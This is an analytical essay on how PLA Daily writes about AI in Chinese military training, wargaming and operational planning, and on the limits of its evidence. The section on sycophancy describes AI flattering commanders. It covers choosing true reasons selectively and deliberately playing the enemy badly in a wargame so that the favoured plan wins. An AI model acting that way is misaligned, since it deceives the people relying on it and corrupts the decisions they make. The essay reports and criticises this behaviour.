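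The commander orders the jamming team to cut the drone's data link, and a green arc on the screen shows the beam covering the target. The exercise controllers reply that the drone can resist jamming. It keeps approaching, to five kilometres away, then three, then one. A vehicle's gunsight locks on to it while the system adjusts for wind, humidity and the drone's movement. The reporters don't say whether the crew hit it.

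The brigade had previously simulated combat by trying things out on computers and then checking them in the field. The reporters write that this training improved results, but that soldiers often felt they were "playing a video game". The simulation looked like a battlefield but lacked the tension of a place where soldiers must not make mistakes or hesitate. The brigade then used AI to upgrade the system. It now maps the positions and actions of real crews and equipment into the virtual battlefield in real time, where a blue force run by AI can fire digital munitions at them. A brigade leader says crews can now experience being suppressed and outwitted.

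This is a sensible answer to part of the complaint. A crew that has to move a real vehicle before a drone arrives can be late, get in another crew's way or find that something has broken, and a player at a screen avoids most of these problems. But digital munitions can't hurt anyone, and the only evidence that the tension has returned is what the brigade's leaders and the reporters felt. The reporters also don't say how the AI blue force chooses its actions or whether it copies a particular enemy, so it may imitate a foreign air force well or may just be difficult to train against.

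Officers used to grade exercises partly by impression. The new scoring system records which crew reacted slowly and where coordination broke down, and a company commander who led the red side says this made vague feelings about training clear. PLA Daily's essayists like this kind of feedback. An essay of 17 September 2026 opens with a fighter pilot who finishes a manoeuvre in a virtual dogfight and immediately sees data curves and a tactical assessment on the screen. A more general essay of 25 August argued that the technologies changing war are changing military training too. Timing a crew to the second helps an instructor find the slow step, but it measures only how the crew performs in the simulation, and a crew can learn to do what the system scores highly.

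### Who flies the digital enemy

In PLA Daily, a "digital" opponent can be a person flying a simulator rather than an AI. On 18 August 2026 Li Jianqing and Chen Liqiang reported a fight between four real jets and four "digital fighters" that ran from day into night. People flew all four digital fighters from distant ground simulators, two of them by remote link from another unit. These pilots tried several new tactics that impressed the red side.

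The air force uses "virtual forces" (*xubing*) to mean simulated aircraft with human pilots and "digital forces" (*shubing*) to mean AI, according to Xiao Hang and Li Jianwen's report of 11 November 2026. It trains the AI on large amounts of data from air combat and electronic warfare, and the AI then keeps developing new tactics on its own. In one exercise, real aircraft fought both kinds while a computer decided in real time who had hit whom. The air force is also drawing up rules for how the virtual and digital forces take part and for how engineers train and test the AI. The report gives no win rates, and it was published on the air force's 77th anniversary, when bad news was unlikely to appear.

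A pilot who took part praised the AI as an opponent. The pilot said that opponents used to be the same people following a prepared script, while the AI had no habits of thought, was not bound by the loads that an aircraft and its pilot can stand, and could attack in repeated waves from many directions. But an enemy pilot has habits, and blacks out in a turn that is too tight. Guy Snodgrass, a former instructor at the US Navy's TOPGUN fighter school, told Business Insider, speaking of Fang's simulator, that if the AI doesn't fight like a real opponent, "you're really just training human operators to fight AI". That objection has weakened somewhat since 2021, because a pilot today is more likely to meet an uncrewed aircraft, but it still holds for a pilot who expects to meet an F-35.

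### Improvement, cost and carry-over

PLA Daily makes its most specific claims about trainees' improvement in articles on software that doesn't simulate an enemy. On 11 July 2026, Yao Chunming and Tang Jun described a debriefing system for pilots, who had been reading their flight data by hand, often late into the night. The new software produced a report as soon as they landed. One pilot, Yu Zehao, finished converting to a new type of aircraft in noticeably less time than expected. On 27 October, Yu Hui and Fu Lishuang described military telephone operators practising on a speech platform that added battlefield noise. Hao Shihan, a young operator who had been scoring close to the pass mark, worked through nearly a hundred simulated emergencies, and the platform's weekly report showed steady gains.

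Both stories are believable, since people generally get better at a task when they practise more and quickly learn what they did wrong. Neither gives a figure for the improvement or a comparison with trainees who used the old method. An instructor with eight years' experience also chose Hao's exercises, and the report on Hao's progress came from the training platform itself. A unit's leader says most recruits did much better in a recent test, which is better evidence, but gives no scores.

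| Source and subject | AI wins | Trainees improve | Costs less | Carries over to combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Brief on Prophet 1.0 | 7–1 and 3–1 | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| China Brief on Xiao Yi | 6–2 | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Tate and Business Insider on Fang Guoyu | Yes, no score | Commander's opinion | Only if realistic, says Snodgrass | Open question |
| Zhang Kejin and colleagues on the Rocket Force | No result | Claimed, no figures | Claimed, no figures | Asserted in a comment |
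| Li and Chen on human-flown digital fighters | No AI | Claimed, no figures | Claimed, no figures | To live training only |
| Xiao and Li on AI digital forces | No result | Claimed, no figures | No claim | Claimed, no figures |
| Yao and Tang on debriefing | No opponent | One pilot | Time saved, no figures | No claim |
| Yu and Fu on telephone operators | No opponent | Claimed, no figures | Labour saved, no figures | No claim |

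The claim that simulated training costs less is the easiest to accept, at least per hour of training. In the fight that Li and Chen describe, four jets flew instead of the eight otherwise needed, which halves the fuel and wear, not counting the price of the simulators. But the saving shrinks as training becomes more realistic. Zhang Kejin and colleagues say that the Rocket Force brigade avoids much of the expense of moving troops and of arranging and guarding a site, yet the upgrade they admire puts real troops and equipment back into the exercise.

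The claim that skill carries over to combat has the least evidence. Li and Chen quote a leader who says that realistic training has confirmed some of the ideas pilots developed in simulators. Training in real aircraft is closer to combat, but the opponents are still Chinese and nobody is firing. Zhang Kejin goes much further in a comment printed beside the Rocket Force report, writing that the line between training and combat is dissolving and that "training is fighting" has become a reality. The report contains no evidence for this.

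In a more sober PLA Daily commentary on 25 November 2026, Zhang Xicheng complained that some units still command new equipment by old habit, and that smart devices whose data nobody can share are just ornaments. Zhang wrote that however good a system is, it will not become real fighting ability if it stays in the laboratory and the showroom and never faces an opponent. Zhang recommended more realistic training, which is the closest the PLA can get to a combat test in peacetime.

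## Planning with AI and the commander's authority

In operational planning, commanders and staff set aims, compare courses of action and assign forces. Bad advice from AI at this stage could lose a battle, whereas an AI opponent that teaches the wrong lesson in an exercise wastes some training. PLA Daily's writers still want AI used in planning, and speed is the reason they give most confidently.

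### The argument from speed

On 18 May 2021, PLA Daily (2021) printed an essay by Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu on the "OODA" cycle. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act, the steps that the American fighter pilot John Boyd thought every combatant repeats. The side that completes them faster can act before the other has caught up. According to the essay, the cycle took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, while in the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh drones found and struck targets almost at once. In the essay's view, decisions based only on a commander's experience therefore look "dull and slow".

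The essay gives no source for its figures, which imply that the cycle became 432 times shorter between 1991 and 2003. It also doesn't define when a cycle starts or ends, and the figures probably don't all measure the same thing. Three days, the figure for 1991, is about how long a headquarters might need to choose a day's bombing targets and get orders to the squadrons. Ten minutes, the figure for 2003, sounds more like the time between spotting one vehicle and hitting it with an aircraft already overhead. American planners spent more than a year planning the invasion of Iraq.

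Even if the figures are right, nearly all of the fall came before modern machine learning, so they are better evidence for data links, drones and guided bombs than for AI. A narrower argument remains, which is that a staff that expects a missile minutes after the enemy finds its command post has to revise plans quickly, and some decisions, such as whether to fire at an incoming missile, leave no time for a meeting.

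The essay mostly lists dangers. One is that commanders will face incomplete intelligence and unclear rules of engagement, which a faster cycle won't fix. Another is that the risk grows as machines become more autonomous. On the same page, Li Wei and Liang Xiaoping argued for AI in strategic wargames for reasons that have little to do with speed. They wanted staffs to replay a problem many times, with software helping to find which factors change the outcome. This is a better reason than speed to use AI before a war, when planners have months. They also wanted the blue force to portray the enemy as too strong rather than too weak, and people to lead the assessment.

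### Yang Lan's division of labour

PLA Daily's fullest recent account of how people and machines should divide planning work is Yang Lan (2026), *把握好智能化联合作战筹划中的辩证关系* ("Handling the Dialectical Relationships in Intelligentized Joint Operational Planning"), published on 20 October. In Yang's summary, people set the direction, machines game out the options and people decide.

Suppose a headquarters has to get a brigade across a river by dawn. The commander sets that aim and a limit on losses. Software searches drone footage and reports for possible crossing points, tests three plans many times against a simulated enemy, and flags that two of them depend on the same bridge. The commander then picks a plan, changes it or rejects all three. Under Yang's scheme, people also keep the power to make major changes later and to commit the main forces. Yang's reason is that planning requires value judgments,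 experience and a grasp of strategic intent, which machines can't replace.

But Yang also wants software to compare the plan with events and help fine-tune it by the minute or even the second. No commander can approve changes at that rate, so Yang would fix the strategic limits, core aims and overall layout in advance and loosen control over tactical details. Yang doesn't specify whether that looser authority goes to junior officers or to the software. Small changes can also add up. If a program keeps moving ammunition and reconnaissance toward the northern crossing, the southern one may be impossible by midnight, although nobody has decided to abandon it. And a commander who chooses among three plans has less control than it seems if the software has already discarded a better one.

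Other contributors to PLA Daily set different limits on AI's authority. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida's 2022 study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an April 2019 article by Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science. They would give AI command authority in air, missile and network defence, where human reactions are too slow, except in politically sensitive or complex cases. AI could also take over part of campaign planning, but people would keep the decisions on when to start and end combat and on weapons that can kill in large numbers. Li Minghai, the author of the "algorithm game", went further in January 2019 and predicted strategic decisions with no human involvement if neural networks advanced enough. That forecast, which PLA Daily published, is at odds with the newspaper's usual position.

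PLA Daily stated that position plainly on 31 December 2024. According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), PLA Daily argued that AI can help with data analysis, simulation and planning but works within preset limits and often lacks originality. The objection about originality is odd, because AlphaGo had impressed military authors with its originality. The argument from responsibility is stronger, because a program can't be held responsible for a lost battalion, however clever it becomes.

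The government also invokes the same doctrine in foreign affairs. In March 2026, when asked about American military AI, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin called for human primacy and warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies.

### Arms races, bad data and hidden uncertainty

PLA Daily had printed reasons for caution well before then. In the essay of 7 May 2020 that warned of pressure to strike first, Xu and Yang used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why countries would field AI before it was reliable. Adopting AI early gives a country an advantage if its rival holds back and keeps it from falling behind if the rival goes ahead, so both sides adopt it and end up with systems neither fully trusts.

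Speed makes this worse because if blue's software can find red's missile sites and plan an attack on them within minutes, red has to fire early or risk losing them. Blue knows this, so it also has a reason to go first. The faster cycle that attracts planners also removes the hours in which someone might discover that an alarm was false. Xu and Yang added that several AI systems on one battlefield might interpret events in conflicting ways, and that an opponent could mistake an unmanned vehicle on reconnaissance for an attack.

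Yang Lan repeats Xu and Yang's warning about poisoned data, adds one about advice that nobody can explain, and calls for traceable algorithms, safety assessments before a system enters service, and rules on who is responsible for what. A PLA Daily essay of 5 November 2026 argues that although AI makes the battlefield more transparent, uncertainty survives in less visible form at every link of the command chain. An officer who sees a blank patch on a map knows to send a scout, but may not realize one is needed if a program has filled the patch with a guess that looks certain.

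### Software that tells commanders what they want to hear

On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily warned about AI sycophancy, the tendency to distort facts to please a user. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the article called it a "severe threat" and listed command, intelligence assessment and operational wargaming among the activities at risk.

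The fault comes largely from training. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to earn higher ratings. A state television report carried by Dahe the day before explained that people tend to give higher marks to answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. Zheng Xiaolong, a researcher at the institute that built AlphaWar, said in the report that methods based on such feedback could reduce the problem but probably not eliminate it. China Youth Daily describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which 11 models endorsed users' behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. The participants trusted and preferred the flattering answers.

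Kong Ximing and Xu Nan point out in China Youth Daily that such a model can mislead while giving only true reasons, by choosing and ordering them to suit the user. A staff officer who asks why the general's plan is best may get five accurate arguments for it and no mention of the bridge.

In a wargame, the model could also flatter the commander by playing the enemy badly. Say the commander's plan for red succeeds 80 per cent of the time if blue's reserve waits, and 30 per cent if the reserve attacks at once. A good blue player attacks at once. A model playing blue that has picked up which plan the commander favours might wait in half the games, each time giving a plausible reason, such as a fuel shortage. Red would then win 55 per cent of the games, compared with 30 per cent against a good blue player.

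This danger applies mainly to language models trained on human ratings, because a program that learns only from winning and losing isn't rewarded for pleasing anyone. Scripted wargames had the same problem long before AI. The legal and military literature has begun to treat the problem as organizational as well as technical. *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), for example, examines its technical, organizational and operational causes in AI that supports targeting and planning. One obvious precaution is to withhold red's preferred plan from the model that plays blue.

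### Counting the promise

Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, measured how often PLA Daily insists on human command. The study, published in August 2026, covers January 2018 to June 2026. About 57,000 of the more than 145,000 articles in the study deal with AI, command or Party control.

| Articles in PLA Daily | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
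| Affirm the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Affirmations per hundred AI articles | 4.7 | 6.1 | 1.3 times |

The promise therefore grew slightly faster than the coverage of AI, but only about 6% of AI articles in 2025 contained it. Articles that link AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, and the promise became only slightly more common among them. Most of the rise from 45 to 153 seems to reflect the newspaper writing more about AI and command in general.

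Lim searched the full texts for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander, with wording such as "the commander decides". Neither a person nor an automated classifier sorted the articles one by one. The method is consistent and easy to repeat, but it counts a passing slogan the same as a full-page argument and can miss articles that make the point in unusual words. It also doesn't separate training or wargaming from other uses of AI, so these figures don't show whether PLA Daily has become more cautious about AI blue forces.

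Lim interprets the counts as a sign of the PLA's commitment to this position, but they could have other explanations. Authors may add the phrase because it is safe, or editors may repeat it because they fear that officers already rely too much on software. Lim suggests a further motive, that defending the commander's role protects professional officers' standing against both algorithms and political actors. Arguments in operational language outnumber those about Party control by well over 20 to one, though Lim cautions that the two are hard to separate in the PLA.

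### The purges

Lim argues more broadly that Xi Jinping is removing the commanders on whom the promise depends. By August 2026, five of the six officers Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone. The one who remained, Zhang Shengmin, had made his career in discipline inspection. The post of chief of the Joint Staff Department, which runs operational planning, was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of key military posts had permanent holders.

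The PLA has since begun to fill some of those gaps. In August, Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported new full generals in key commands but acting or unconfirmed officers in many other posts. In November, The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) identified new theatre commanders from their insignia and seats at a meeting. The generals' experience is harder to replace, but the PLA was going to lose much of it anyway. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that the Politburo expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in September, and Zhang was already in his mid-seventies.

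A PLA Daily editorial argued that expelling top generals would promote the military's "purity and honour" and help it carry out its missions, according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026).

The contradiction is also weaker than Lim suggests. The paper defends human command partly because commanders have judgment and partly because only a person can bear responsibility. Purges weaken the first argument, since a new commander may judge badly, but not the second, since an inexperienced general can be held responsible just as a veteran can.

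Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of PLA procurement requests, concluded that China's leaders may want AI to compensate for an officer corps they consider weak. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that leaders troubled by corruption might use AI to protect themselves from disloyal officers. Lim criticizes this rival theory because PLA Daily gives almost no support to the idea that AI would substitute for officers. But PLA Daily's statements about final authority would all still be true if AI wrote most of a plan and a weak commander signed it.

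Lim's argument about data is stronger. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and planning software that relies on their reports will overestimate what those units can do. For example, if a missile unit reports a 90 per cent hit rate when the true rate is 60 per cent, software set to require a 99 per cent chance of hitting a target will assign two missiles when about five are needed. If the plan depends on hitting ten such targets, the software will calculate a 90 per cent chance of success when the real chance is 17 per cent.

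False reporting is a real enough risk that the Commission wrote a warning against "fabricated training results" into disciplinary rules at the end of 2025. PLA Daily often discusses data quality, and the number of articles connecting it with AI rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found similar worries among Chinese experts about how the PLA collects and manages data and tests its systems. But Lim found no article that connects pressure to misreport within the military with the data its AI depends on. Perhaps nobody at the paper has made the connection, or the paper can't print it because that would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. Lim thinks open sources can't show which explanation is right.

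Lim expects this problem to be smaller in systems that learn mainly from sensors, such as those that track submarines. Wargames fall between these and the most affected systems, because some of the hit rates and reload times in a simulator may come from units with a reason to exaggerate.
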